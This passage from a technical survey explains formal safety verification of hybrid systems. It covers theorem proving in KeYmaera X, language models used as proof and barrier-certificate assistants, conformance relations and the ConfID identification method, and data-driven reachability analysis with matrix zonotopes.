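Deductive verification derives safety from axioms by rules of inference, and a computer checks each step. For hybrid systems, the theorem prover KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic, which represents the system as a short program with assignments, tests, choices, loops and differential equations. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α. The safety of the heater becomes

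19.5 ≤ x ≤ 20.5 → [(thermostat; flow)*] 17 ≤ x ≤ 23,

where the star means that the program repeats any number of times.

To prove a statement about a loop, the user supplies a formula J, the loop invariant, and shows that the initial condition implies J, that J implies safety, and that one pass through the loop preserves J. Similar rules for differential equations let the user prove that a formula stays true along the motion by examining derivatives, without solving the equation.

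The logic allows symbols in place of numbers, which suits a model with uncertain coefficients. Suppose the heater's flows are ax + p when on and ax + q when off, with 0 < a < 1, and the thresholds are still 19 and 21. The room would settle at p/(1 − a) with the heater always on and at q/(1 − a) with it always off. The interval from 19a + q to 21a + p is invariant if the first temperature is at least 19a + q and the second is at most 21a + p.

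Suppose a learner can only determine that a is between 0.88 and 0.92, p between 2.9 and 3.1, and q between 0.9 and 1.1. Both conditions hold for all these values, and the temperature stays between 17.62 and 22.42, so one theorem covers every heater in the range. The theorem does not cover errors of a different form, such as the effect of an open door, but the additive margin does if the error is within its bound.

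Someone still has to find J and choose the rules. Kabra and colleagues studied a nuclear coolant system that has to absorb enough heat while limiting the coolant it discharges. An expert took three days to prove this by hand.

### Language models as proof assistants

Proofs are difficult to find but routine to check, so an unreliable source of suggestions can still be useful. A wrong suggestion wastes time, but the checker rejects it.

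Kabra and colleagues connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises the lessons from the attempt and tries again. The five test problems included train brakes, a chemical reaction and the coolant system. Several were hybrid games, in which an opponent controls the uncertain events. The pipeline proved all five, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. When the researchers replaced the summaries with a full list of past attempts, the pipeline proved only two.

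In one problem, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers but can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. In GPT-5's 49-line proof, the department adds just enough animals to bring both populations to their equilibrium, where they stay until the next opportunity. The loop invariant is that each population is between its minimum and its equilibrium, inclusive. The eight attempts at this proof cost $15.60 in total and took about two hours, compared with $12.70 and 87 minutes for the coolant system.

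Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, used language models to find barrier certificates for 100 systems with one to eight variables. For 68 of them, the model also had to design a controller. The pipeline retrieves a similar solved problem, asks the model for a certificate, tests it at 5,000 sampled states, and passes it to SMT solvers. The model then uses any counterexamples to revise its answer. One certificate, B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, is simple enough to check by hand. It is for a system in which each step shrinks the distance from the origin to a hundredth of its previous value.

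SMT solvers struggle with functions such as sines and exponentials. Taheri and colleagues sometimes replaced these with polynomial approximations, but Cao and colleagues object that this proves a slightly different statement. They keep the original conditions and, when the solvers cannot settle one, have a language model write a proof in Lean, a general proof assistant. In one problem, no available solver could handle a cosine term, but Lean accepted the model's third attempt. Their 105 problems cover stability as well as safety, and they solved eight of the ten problems that BarrierBench left open.

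| Study | Problems | Simpler method | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues, GPT-5 | 5 | 0 (existing automation) | 5 |
| Taheri and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 41 (one prompt) | 90 |
| Taheri and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | 100 | 17 (one prompt) | 46 |
| Cao and colleagues | 105 | 63 (one proposal, no feedback) | 81 |

Cao and colleagues also compared solvers and Lean on the 81 certificates that their full method had verified. On the 41 polynomial systems, the solvers verified every certificate in less than two seconds on average, while Lean verified 30 and took over eight minutes each. On the other 40, the solvers verified 18 and Lean verified 34. Sending each condition to the more suitable tool verified all 81.

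These results do not yet extend to large learned automata. Each system in BarrierBench and in the benchmark of Cao and colleagues has a single law of motion, without modes or guards. The problems of Kabra and colleagues include switching, but people wrote them with few modes and a clear physical logic that a proof can use. With one function per mode, a certificate for the engine model that Gurung and colleagues learned would need 37 functions that together satisfy 37 flow conditions and 137 switch conditions.

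## Adding uncertainty until the model covers the measured system

The safety margins in the previous section require a bound on the learning error, which learning algorithms rarely provide. Engineers can obtain one from recordings of the system by keeping the learned model as the nominal model and adding bounded disturbances just large enough for the enlarged model to reproduce every recorded run. Premise 2 of the safety argument, that the model covers the real system, then holds for those runs. For new runs it holds only with a probability calculated in a later section.

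### A disturbance bound for the heater

Suppose an engineer logs a real room's temperature for five minutes. From each reading, the engineer predicts the next temperature using the flow for the current mode, which the thermostat rule determines.

| Minute | Measured (°C) | Mode | Predicted next | Measured next | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | off | 19.00 | 18.8 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 18.8 | on | 19.92 | 20.1 | +0.18 |
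| 2 | 20.1 | on | 21.09 | 21.0 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 21.0 | off | 19.90 | 20.0 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 20.0 | off | 19.00 | 18.9 | −0.10 |

The enlarged model adds a disturbance d to both flows, so the next temperature is 0.9x + 3 + d or 0.9x + 1 + d, where |d| ≤ α. The model can reproduce a step of the log if α is at least the size of the error in that step, so the smallest α that works for every step is the largest error, 0.20. With d = −0.20 in the first minute, +0.18 in the second and so on, the model follows the whole log, because each step starts where the last one ended.

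The previous section showed that the interval [17.9, 22.1] is invariant under disturbances of up to 0.2 degrees, so the enlarged model is safe for all time. The real room is also safe if the original model's one-step errors never exceed 0.2 degrees, but five readings are not enough to establish that. If the thermometer is inaccurate, the bound applies to the readings, not the true temperature.

### Three conformance relations

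In the heater example, the log contained the whole continuous state. A sensor often records only part of it, and then there are several ways for a model to cover a system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow and colleagues, November 2026), which introduces a method called ConfID, compares three of these ways. All three refer to test cases, each consisting of a planned starting state and sequence of inputs. Disturbances can make one test case lead to many different runs.

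| Relation | What the model M must be able to produce | What carries over from M to the system S |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | every output of S at the step where it occurs, not necessarily all in one run | safety properties of the outputs |
| Trace conformance | every output trace of S as a whole | also the order and timing of outputs within a run |
| Simulation conformance | every run of S, with the same internal states and outputs | also properties of the internal states |

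Each relation in the table implies the ones above it. For the heater, "the room never exceeds 23 degrees" is a safety property, so reachset conformance is enough to transfer it. "Whenever the room falls to 19 degrees, it is back at 20 within three minutes" concerns the order of events, so it needs trace conformance. A limit on the temperature of the heating element, which the room thermometer does not measure, needs simulation conformance. Establishing this requires measurements of the full state, which may be available if S is itself a detailed simulation.

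Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum to show that a system may be unable to produce a sequence of values even when each value lies in the reachable set for its step. The pendulum hangs at rest, and a single disturbance in the first step shifts its angle by either a or −a without giving it any velocity. One step later, its angle is unchanged. The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps, so the sequence "a, then −a" fits both sets. The pendulum cannot produce this sequence, because only one shift occurs.

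A model can contain every measured value even if no single run of the model reproduces the measurements. *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example. The system's output is a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5, while the model's output starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and never changes. The model is reachset conformant because its reachable set, [−1, 1], always contains the wave. A proof that the model's output stays at or below 1 also holds for the system, but a proof that the output is constant does not.

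Reachset conformance is still the right relation for safety. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes it as both sufficient and necessary for transferring safety properties. The first section explained why it is sufficient. It is necessary because the unsafe set could be everything outside M's reachable set. M never enters that set, so M is safe. If M's safety carries over to S, then S never leaves M's reachable set either, which is reachset conformance.

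### How ConfID finds the uncertainty

ConfID starts from a nominal model of the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + e_x(k),

y(k) = g(x(k), u(k)) + e_y(k),

where y is the output and u contains both control inputs and disturbances. The functions f and g can come from physics or from ordinary learning, and ConfID does not change them. It finds the sizes of the uncertainties in the starting state and in u. The terms e_x and e_y correct for linearisation, as explained below.

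Each uncertainty set is a zonotope centred at zero. The engineer chooses the directions of its generators v₁, …, v_m, and ConfID computes a scaling factor α_i ≥ 0 for each. The pendulum model has five scaling factors, one each for the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, a disturbance to the angle and the measurement noise.

A deviation z between measurement and prediction lies in the zonotope if there are numbers λ_i between −1 and 1 with

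z = λ₁α₁v₁ + … + λ_mα_mv_m.

Both λ_i and α_i are unknown, so this condition contains products of unknowns. Replacing each product λ_iα_i with a single variable β_i gives

z = β₁v₁ + … + β_mv_m, where |β_i| ≤ α_i.

These conditions are linear. The β variables are the disturbances that explain a measurement, and the α variables are their permitted sizes.

The three relations differ only in how the β variables may be used:

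- For reachset conformance, every time step has its own β variables, so the disturbances that explain the third reading need not agree with those that explain the fourth.
- For trace conformance, one sequence of disturbances has to explain all the readings in a run.
- For simulation conformance, ConfID cuts each run into single steps and starts each step from the measured state, as in the heater table. The state summarises everything about the past that matters for the future, so the separate steps join up into a complete run.

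Reachset conformance, the weakest of the three relations, usually takes the most computation to establish. For ten steps of the pendulum, the formulas give 185 auxiliary variables per run for reachset conformance, 32 for trace conformance and 30 for simulation conformance. On a simulated quadrotor drone over 20 steps, establishing reachset conformance took 98 seconds on average, compared with 4.8 for trace conformance and 1.2 for simulation conformance.

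Very large scaling factors would satisfy all the constraints, so ConfID looks for the ones that keep the model's reachable output sets small. It measures the size of a set by adding up its widths along several rotated axes. The total is a weighted sum of the scaling factors, so the task is a linear program, which solvers handle reliably. The weights depend on how much each uncertainty enlarges the output sets. In the heater's on mode, for example, a disturbance of up to 0.1 degrees per minute can eventually shift the temperature by 1 degree, but sensor noise of up to 0.1 degrees shifts a reading by at most 0.1. When either could explain the data, the program therefore tends to scale up the noise rather than the disturbance.

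Sometimes the program has no solution, and the engineer has to add a direction or change the nominal model. For example, if the engineer's directions allow no disturbance to the pendulum's angle, the next angle in the model always equals the current angle plus the velocity times the step length. A single measured pair of states that violates this equation makes simulation conformance impossible, however large the other uncertainties are.

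### Compensating for the linearised model

These calculations are exact for linear models. For a nonlinear model, ConfID linearises f and g along the predicted run and requires the measurements to lie in the sets of the linearised model, so the nonlinear model might still not cover some of them.

ConfID closes this gap by adding extra disturbances, e_x and e_y, to the nonlinear model. Suppose the linearised model reaches a measured state, but the nonlinear model misses it by ℓ under the same inputs. If e_x can take the value −ℓ, it cancels the error, and the nonlinear model reaches the measured state too. ConfID therefore computes an enclosure of all possible linearisation errors and lets e_x and e_y take the negatives of those errors. The nonlinear model can then reach everything the linearised model can.

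ConfID checks measurements against a set that lies inside the model's true reachable set, so any sound verification tool will include the measurements that pass. Lützow and Althoff explain that their earlier framework may instead check against an over-approximation of the reachable set, which can contain measurements the model cannot reach. Safety then carries over only if the verification tool uses the same algorithm or a coarser one, because a more precise tool might exclude those measurements. The drawback of ConfID is that standard tools add their own bound on the linearisation error, which makes the sets larger than necessary.

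### Results on a pendulum, a drone and an industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on two simulated systems whose nominal models were deliberately wrong. The simulated pendulum was 5% longer than the modelled one, and the simulated quadrotor had 5% more mass and rotational inertia than its model. In each of 50 repetitions, ConfID received 200 recorded runs of ten steps, and the researchers checked the resulting model on 100 new runs. The table shows the average share of new runs that the model could reproduce.

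| Relation required of the model | Pendulum, output traces | Pendulum, states and outputs | Quadrotor, output traces | Quadrotor, states and outputs | Quadrotor, relative set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trace conformance | 98% | 5% | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |

The reachset-conformant models behaved as reachset conformance requires. The pendulum model's reachable sets, for example, contained all the outputs of 99% of the new runs. But neither model could reproduce any of the new traces, so using them to verify the order of events would give no guarantee about the measured system.

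Trace conformance enlarged the quadrotor's sets by only 1% and was faster to compute, so there was little reason to use the weaker relation for this system. Simulation conformance enlarged the sets by a factor of 1.67 per output dimension, which is how the table reports set size. Because the quadrotor has two outputs, its horizontal and vertical position, this means about 2.8 times the area, and the drone would need more room to pass an obstacle.

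A simpler method builds a box from the largest prediction error in each coordinate and rescales it on held-out runs. On the quadrotor, the box method's trace-conformant models had sets 1.30 times the reference size and covered 91% of new runs on average. ConfID's structured sets were smaller and covered more of the new runs. For reachset conformance, ConfID's models covered at least 90% of the new runs in every repetition, while the box method fell below 90% in up to 16 of the 50 repetitions.

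A separate quadrotor experiment tested the compensation for linearisation error by scaling the disturbances from a quarter to four times their usual size. Without compensation, the coverage of the simulation-conformant models fell from about 90% to 70%. With it, the models reproduced every training run at every scale and about 96% of the new runs. The compensation made the sets 7% larger at the smallest scale and 30% larger at the largest. Leaving it out affected trace-conformant models less, because the uncertainty along a whole run can absorb most of the linearisation error.

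The third system was a real six-joint KUKA industrial robot, and the researchers used published measurements of it. The trace-conformant models covered about 98% of new half-second windows. Friction, which changes sign when a joint reverses, caused a problem for the simulation-conformant models. The nominal model represents this change with tanh(20v), where v is the joint velocity. This function rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as v goes from −0.1 to 0.1, and its second derivative reaches about 300 in between. ConfID uses second derivatives to bound the linearisation error. Over several steps, a larger error bound widens the set of possible states, which in turn increases the error bound. The bound diverged for these models, so the researchers could report multi-step coverage only for the linearised version.

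The friction term approximates a switch with a smooth function. Making the function steeper brings it closer to a true switch but makes the bound worse.

### From testing a model to identifying one

Early work on reachset conformance tested existing models. According to Roehm and colleagues' 2016 paper, Althoff and Dolan compared a complex model with a simple one in 2012. They used a random search to find as many reachable states of the complex model as possible, used reachability analysis to over-approximate the reachable states of the simple model, and compared the bounding boxes of the two sets. The test did not rest on a formal definition of conformance.

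The 2016 paper gave that definition for hybrid automata, along with a more precise test. The older test used a box around the zonotope, so it missed violations that fell inside the box but outside the zonotope. The new one checks the zonotope's extent in many directions. It also allows for measurement error by counting a reading as a counterexample only if every true value consistent with it lies outside the model's set. A model may therefore pass even if some of the system's true values fall slightly outside that set. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) describes such checks, which CORA now includes.

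Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) then let an optimiser choose the uncertainty for linear robot models in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*. In a linear model, the uncertainty around the predicted output is the same for every input sequence, so they can subtract the prediction from each measurement and enclose all the differences at a given time in a single set, however many tests there are. Liu and colleagues also point out that simulation relations can be too restrictive for a system with many states if only a few outputs matter for verification.

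Lützow and Althoff extended reachset-conformant identification to nonlinear models and to three levels of prior knowledge. If the engineer knows the dynamics, the optimiser finds only the uncertainty sets. If some parameters are unknown, it finds those too, and if nothing is known, it also fits the dynamics. In the last two cases the optimiser is not guaranteed to find the best model in finite time, but any model that satisfies the constraints covers the data. ConfID returns to a fixed nominal model and adds the two stronger relations.

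Others aimed at coverage of states the data never visited. Sadraddini and Belta (2018), in *Formal Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Identification and Control Synthesis*, fit a piecewise affine system, a model whose regions each have their own linear-plus-constant dynamics. They assume known constants κ₀, κ_x and κ_u such that any two recorded or unrecorded steps of the real system satisfy

‖x₂⁺ − x₁⁺‖ ≤ κ₀ + κ_x‖x₂ − x₁‖ + κ_u‖u₂ − u₁‖,

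where x⁺ is the state after x. Each sample then limits what the system can do nearby. The algorithm first chooses the regions and their dynamics to minimise the largest error at the samples. For each region, it then finds the greatest distance between the model's prediction and any behaviour that the samples and constants allow. This distance gives the size of a disturbance box for the region. The resulting model provably contains every behaviour of the real system, including those at untested states, as long as the constants are right. As with the Lipschitz constants in the previous section, an estimate from the same data is not enough.

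Suppose an engineer has samples of the heater's on mode every half degree and knows only that κ₀ = 0 and κ_x = 1.5, while the true constant is 0.9. As far as the engineer knows, the next temperature between samples could differ from 0.9x + 3 by up to 0.24 degrees, so the disturbance bound is 0.24 even though the model is exact. Halving the sample spacing would halve the bound.

Extra data therefore has opposite effects in the two methods. A new sample can only narrow what Sadraddini and Belta's constants allow, whereas each new run in ConfID adds constraints, so the smallest achievable set size can only grow or stay the same. With few runs, ConfID's sets may be small because the recordings contain little variety.

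### The price of coverage

As the first section showed, widening a model can make its safety proof fail, and a single unusual minute in a recording is enough to cause this. The heater's safe range stays invariant only for one-step errors of up to 1.1 degrees. If the log includes a minute with the door open, which leaves the room 3 degrees colder than predicted, the disturbance bound rises to 3 degrees for every minute, including those with the door closed, and the proof fails. If the engineer dropped that minute from the log, the model would not cover something that really happens. A better remedy is to put a sensor on the door and include its reading in the nominal model. The large disturbance then applies only when the door is open, and the safety question becomes how often and for how long it may be open.

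Widening the disturbances to cover the system can leave a guarantee too weak to rule out a violation, as in a test by Sadraddini and Belta. They simulated two gene products whose concentrations range from 0 to 1, with random disturbances of up to 0.05. From 400 samples, the algorithm fitted a four-region model that missed no sample by more than 0.07. To cover everything the constants allowed, the disturbance boxes needed half-widths between 0.13 and 0.33. The controller had to visit two target regions repeatedly and avoid a forbidden one. A score measured how well each run met these requirements, with negative values for a violation. The planned run scored 0.13, and the disturbances could lower the score by up to 0.33, so the guaranteed minimum was −0.2. All 1,000 simulated runs scored above −0.2.

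A poor nominal model needs large uncertainty sets, however well they are optimised, because the uncertainty has to make up for whatever the model gets wrong. ConfID finds the smallest sets only for the nominal model and uncertainty directions it is given. More directions can give tighter sets, but they weaken the statistical guarantee for new runs. For this reason, the KUKA models used only 7 or 13 scaling factors instead of 24 or more.

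For a large system, a team may have recordings of the parts but not of the whole. Reachset-conformant models of the parts can be combined into a conformant model of the complete system. Lützow and colleagues use this property in their study of car brakes, described in a later section.

### Systems that switch

ConfID requires f and g to be twice continuously differentiable, but the heater's next temperature jumps by 2 degrees at each threshold. The heater table does not have this problem because it uses the known thermostat rule to select a flow at each step. A single bound for the whole system would not have worked. Sadraddini and Belta's inequality, for example, can absorb the jump only if κ₀ is at least 2. With κ₀ = 2, the samples no longer rule out continued heating above 21 degrees, and the model's temperature could approach 30.

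Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, identify a reachset-conformant hybrid automaton by treating each mode separately. Their example is a robot arm that strikes a hard surface. The automaton has one mode for free motion and one for contact, both with linear flows. It has uncertainty sets for the flow and output in each mode and for the reset at each switch. The identification proceeds as follows:

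1. Guess the unknown parameters, which include the arm's effective mass, the stiffness of the contact and the heights at which contact begins and ends.
2. Simulate the nominal automaton and cut each recording at the moments when the simulation switches.
3. For each mode, solve a linear program for the smallest uncertainty sets that cover all the pieces of recordings in that mode. The reset uncertainty provides the set of starting states for each piece.
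4. Adjust the parameters to make the sets smaller, and repeat from step 2.

The heights are the guards, so the method fits them together with the flows and places the cuts where the model switches. If the real arm touches the surface slightly before or after the model switches, the uncertainty sets have to cover the difference.

Tang and Althoff identified a model from ten recordings of a real arm, five at an impact speed of 0.1 metres per second and five at 0.2. The model then covered all 15 runs at three speeds in between. It did not cover the runs at 0.25, where the larger force tilted the arm's mounting, an effect absent from the ten recordings.

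Impacts above 0.2 metres per second can damage the arm, so the researchers added just one recording at 0.25. The new model covered the runs at 0.25 and also those at 0.225, but it was considerably less precise. The uncertainty in the measured contact force grew from about ±154 newtons to about ±240, and the example safety limit was 300. Identifying several models from the same data can recover some precision. Tang and Althoff made one with tighter sets for position and another with tighter sets for force. Both cover the recordings, so an engineer can verify each property on whichever model is more precise for it.

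One recording was also nearly enough to extend the model to a second, longer arm that behaved very differently. The enlarged model covered both arms in every test except the slowest, where some positions of the second arm lay outside the reachable set by less than 0.2 millimetres for 0.05 seconds.

Tang and Althoff supplied the two modes themselves and took only the numerical values from the data. For an automaton with learned modes, an engineer could apply the same procedure to the segments that the learning algorithm assigned to each mode. The uncertainty sets would then also have to cover any misassigned segments, and a single one could enlarge the disturbance bound for a whole mode.

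## Reachable sets for every model that fits the data

ConfID and similar methods keep one nominal model and widen its disturbances until it covers the recordings. An engineer who already has a bound on the noise can instead keep every model that could have produced the data and propagate them all together. If the real system is one of these models, its reachable set lies inside the computed set. This is called data-driven reachability analysis. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) introduced the version described here, and Alanwar, Koch and colleagues extended it in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021).

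### From data to a set of models

Suppose the system is linear,

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k),

with unknown matrices A and B. The noise w(k) stands for everything the linear part does not explain, and the engineer knows a zonotope 𝒲 that contains all its values. The recordings supply T steps. Let X₊ be the matrix whose columns are the states after each step. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the states before each step, each with its input written underneath. If the columns of W are the unknown noise values, the T equations become one:

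X₊ = [A B]·Φ + W.

To isolate [A B], one has to undo the multiplication by Φ. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, there is a matrix H with ΦH = I, and multiplying both sides by H gives

[A B] = (X₊ − W)·H.

Only W is unknown on the right. Letting it range over all the noise that 𝒲 allows produces a set of matrices:

ℳ = { (X₊ − W)·H : every column of W lies in 𝒲 }.

The real [A B] belongs to ℳ because the real noise is among the noise values allowed. ℳ is a matrix zonotope, a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. It has one generator for every noise direction at every recorded step. The usual choice of H is the pseudoinverse of Φ, the solution of ΦH = I with the smallest sum of squared entries.

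The condition on the rows of Φ requires at least as many recorded steps as there are state and input variables combined, and the steps must differ enough. For example, the heater's on mode has an unknown flow ax + p, where p multiplies an input that always equals 1. If every recorded step goes from 20 degrees to 21, the data fit both a = 0.9 with p = 3 and a = 0.8 with p = 5. Repeating the same step a thousand times would not distinguish them, but adding one step from a different temperature satisfies the condition.

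### A scalar example

Consider a system with one state and no input, x⁺ = a·x + w, where x⁺ is the next state and the noise is at most 0.1 in either direction. In the data, state 1 led to 0.95 and state 2 led to 1.75. Here Φ = [1 2], and its pseudoinverse has the entries 0.2 and 0.4. The formula becomes

a = 0.2·(0.95 − w₁) + 0.4·(1.75 − w₂) = 0.89 − 0.2w₁ − 0.4w₂.

The noise terms can add or remove at most 0.06, so a lies in [0.83, 0.95].

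This example is small enough to find the exact set of possible values of a. The first step implies that a is between 0.85 and 1.05, and the second implies that it is between 0.825 and 0.925. Both hold only in [0.85, 0.925], which is 0.075 wide, while the formula's interval is 0.12 wide.

The extra width comes from combinations of noise that are not consistent with any single a. The formula gives a = 0.95 only when w₁ = w₂ = −0.1, so the next states without noise would have been 1.05 and 1.85. But in a linear system, the next state from 2 must be twice the next state from 1, and 1.85 is not twice 1.05. The noise must therefore satisfy 2(0.95 − w₁) = 1.75 − w₂, or 2w₁ − w₂ = 0.15. This limits w₁ to between 0.025 and 0.1, and since a = 0.95 − w₁, the exact set for a is [0.85, 0.925]. Alanwar and colleagues add such equations to the matrix zonotope to get a constrained matrix zonotope. If the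 number of steps equals the number of rows of Φ, there are no such equations and the plain formula is already exact.

Adding data can make the plain formula less precise. The second step alone gives [0.825, 0.925]. The interval from both steps is wider because the pseudoinverse also gives weight to the first step, where the same noise is larger relative to the state.

### Propagating the whole set

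The reachable set now follows from

R(k+1) = ℳ·(R(k) × 𝒰) ⊕ 𝒲,

where R(k) × 𝒰 pairs every state in R(k) with every allowed input. In the scalar example, states between 1 and 1.2 move to [0.83, 1.14], and the noise widens this to [0.73, 1.24]. An engineer who knew that a = 0.9 would get [0.8, 1.18].

Multiplying a matrix zonotope by a zonotope introduces additional error, because the algorithm treats each product of a model factor and a state factor as a new, independent factor. In the example it returns [0.818, 1.14] before adding noise, slightly wider than the true [0.83, 1.14]. The number of generators also grows quickly. With five state variables, five noise directions and 60 recorded steps, ℳ has 300 generators. If the set of states and inputs has eight generators, one multiplication produces 8 + 300 + 2,400 = 2,708, so the tool has to simplify the set after every step.

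The sets also become wider than necessary because the recurrence lets each step use a different matrix from ℳ, while the real A and B stay the same throughout a run. Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, measured the total widening on a simulated system with five variables. For a horizon of four steps, the data-driven sets were on average 2.7 times as wide as those from the true model. For 20 steps they were 79.5 times as wide.

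Longer time steps reduce this loss because they require fewer multiplications. Zhang and colleagues build a second model set from every fourth reading, compute five long steps with it, and fill in the times between them in parallel. This reduced the 20-step ratio from 79.5 to 15.0 and the computing time from 7.3 to 1.8 seconds. The sets are still guaranteed to contain every real run, but they are far too wide for a tight safety margin.

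### One model set for each region

A single model set fitted to data from several regions of a piecewise affine system would mix unrelated flows. Xie, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis for Piecewise Affine Systems*, group the recorded steps by starting region and apply the formula to each group separately. The condition on Φ must hold in every region, so thousands of readings in one region do not make up for too few in another.

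The five-step heater log in the previous section shows how demanding this is. Suppose the engineer knows that the noise is at most 0.2 degrees. In the on mode, 18.8 degrees led to 20.1 and 20.1 led to 21.0, so the slope a is (0.9 ± 0.4)/1.3, or between 0.38 and 1. In the off mode, 20 degrees led once to 18.8 and once to 18.9, and 21 degrees led to 20.0, so a is between 0.8 and 1.5. The true value, 0.9, lies in both ranges, but the off-mode range also includes 1.5, at which a small temperature difference would grow by half every minute. The engineer could exclude values of 1 or more because a room loses heat. The framework of Alanwar and colleagues accepts bounds of this kind on individual matrix entries, as well as partial knowledge of the model.

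An advantage of a set of models over a fixed disturbance bound is that its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In the on mode, the models that fit the log predict noise-free next temperatures spanning 0.4 degrees from a start of 19.5 degrees, which is between the two recorded starts. From 17 degrees, which is outside them, the predictions span 1.5 degrees.

The reachable set can also straddle a boundary and break into pieces. At minute 2 of the heater calculation, the temperature was in [19.9, 20.305] or in [21.495, 21.9), while an ordinary zonotope would have to include everything in between. Xie and colleagues use hybrid zonotopes, which have some generators whose factors can only be −1 or 1. Apart from the open endpoint, one formula describes both heater intervals:

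20.9 + 0.2025α + 0.7975β, where −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β is −1 or 1.

The binary factor β selects the interval and α selects a point in it. A hybrid zonotope can also have linear equations linking its factors, which let it represent a set that a boundary has cut. With b binary generators, it can describe up to 2^b pieces.

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Split the current set by intersecting it with each region.
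2. Propagate each piece with the model set of its region, and add the noise.
3. Unite the results in one hybrid zonotope.

Xie and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated system with two state variables and two regions, separated by the line x₁ = 0. The unknown flow shrinks the state and rotates it in opposite directions on either side of the line. The data-driven sets contained the sets from the true model at every step shown, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps. They also give three methods for narrowing the set with sensor readings, and these methods took between 0.03 and 0.04 seconds on average. That timing test used a system with only one mode, so it did not measure how switching affects the computing time.

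All of this assumes that the regions, and therefore the mode of every data point, are known. For the heater, the engineer must know the thresholds of 19 and 21 degrees and sort every reading correctly, even one at 20.99. The engineer must also include the heater's previous mode as a state variable, because the temperature alone does not determine the mode between the thresholds. If the engineer puts even one step in the wrong group, the guarantee for that group's region is lost, because the region's true dynamics did not produce that step. The next section covers unknown boundaries.

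### Tighter sets from better data and cheaper constraints

Two papers from 2026 reduce the excess width. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design*, by Xie, Raimondo and colleagues, changes both the experiment and the matrix H. During recording, its algorithm chooses each input to add the most information in directions that the earlier data covered poorly. It needs only the states and inputs recorded so far, not the unknown matrices. Afterwards, an optimiser replaces the pseudoinverse with the H that minimises the total size of the generators.

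The test used a simulated system with five state variables and three inputs, and 12 recordings of five steps each. The table compares the volume of the reachable set after six steps with the volume from the true model.

| Inputs | Choice of H | Volume relative to the true model's |
|---|---|---|
| random | pseudoinverse | 64 |
| designed | pseudoinverse | 42 |
| designed | optimised | 17 |

In five dimensions, these ratios correspond to average widths of about 2.3, 2.1 and 1.8 times the true ones. The comparison leaves out constrained matrix zonotopes because finding their volume required too much computation.

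In the scalar example, the optimised H uses only the second step, which gives [0.825, 0.925] instead of [0.83, 0.95]. The new interval is narrower but starts slightly lower. Xie and colleagues infer from the smaller size that the new reachable sets lie inside the old ones, but the example shows that this does not follow. Both intervals contain the real a, so an engineer can use their overlap, [0.83, 0.925].

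The second paper, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (Xie, Fawzy and colleagues, 2026), addresses the computation that the constraints require. It uses results on how noise in a matrix rotates the directions in which the matrix acts. Its bound on this rotation shrinks when the recorded states and inputs are large compared with the noise. In the scalar example, states ten times as large with the same noise would make the interval for *a* one tenth as wide. The bound also increases with the number of generators, which suggests using fewer.

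The nullspace matrix zonotope representation solves the constraints once at the start. In the scalar example, the possible noise values lie on a line segment, so they can all be written as w₁ = 0.0625 + 0.0375η, with η between −1 and 1. Then a = 0.8875 − 0.0375η, which gives the exact interval [0.85, 0.925] with one generator instead of two. With more variables, the possible noise values form a more complicated shape. The method encloses that shape in a zonotope, which also contains some impossible noise values.

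The table gives the seconds needed to compute five steps for a system with five variables.

| Model set | Smaller data set | Larger data set |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix zonotope | 0.0065 | 0.0091 |
| Constrained matrix zonotope | 145.73 | 344.36 |
| Nullspace matrix zonotope | 0.0035 | 0.0048 |

The new method was about 42,000 times as fast as the constrained one on the smaller data set and 72,000 times as fast on the larger. Its reachable sets were slightly larger than the constrained method's on the smaller data set. On the larger one, where a limit of 1,000 generators forced both methods to simplify their sets, its sets were smaller.

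The difference mattered most for a system with strong noise that switches at x₁ = 0. The real system settles, but the sets from the plain matrix zonotope kept growing. An error near the boundary sends part of the set into the wrong region, and later steps can amplify the error. The sets from the nullspace matrix zonotope remained close to those from the true model.

### A known noise bound or an estimated one

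Data-driven reachability and conformant identification both support premise 2 of the safety argument, that the model covers the real system, but they rely on different prior knowledge.

| | Conformant identification with ConfID | Data-driven reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Given in advance | a nominal model and the directions of its uncertainty | the noise bound, the regions, and a linear or linear-plus-constant flow in each |
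| Found from the data | the size of the uncertainty | the set of possible flows |
| Guarantee for new runs | holds with a calculated probability | certain if everything given in advance is right |
| Effect of more data | the smallest uncertainty sets stay the same or grow | the exact set of possible models stays the same or shrinks |

Lützow and colleagues point out that their approach produces a model that an engineer can also use to design a controller. Alanwar and colleagues extend data-driven reachability to polynomial flows, and to other nonlinear flows if the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant. The certain guarantee has the practical advantage of holding for any inputs in the allowed set, even if a new controller chooses inputs unlike the recorded ones, whereas a probability calculated from recordings applies to new runs that arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

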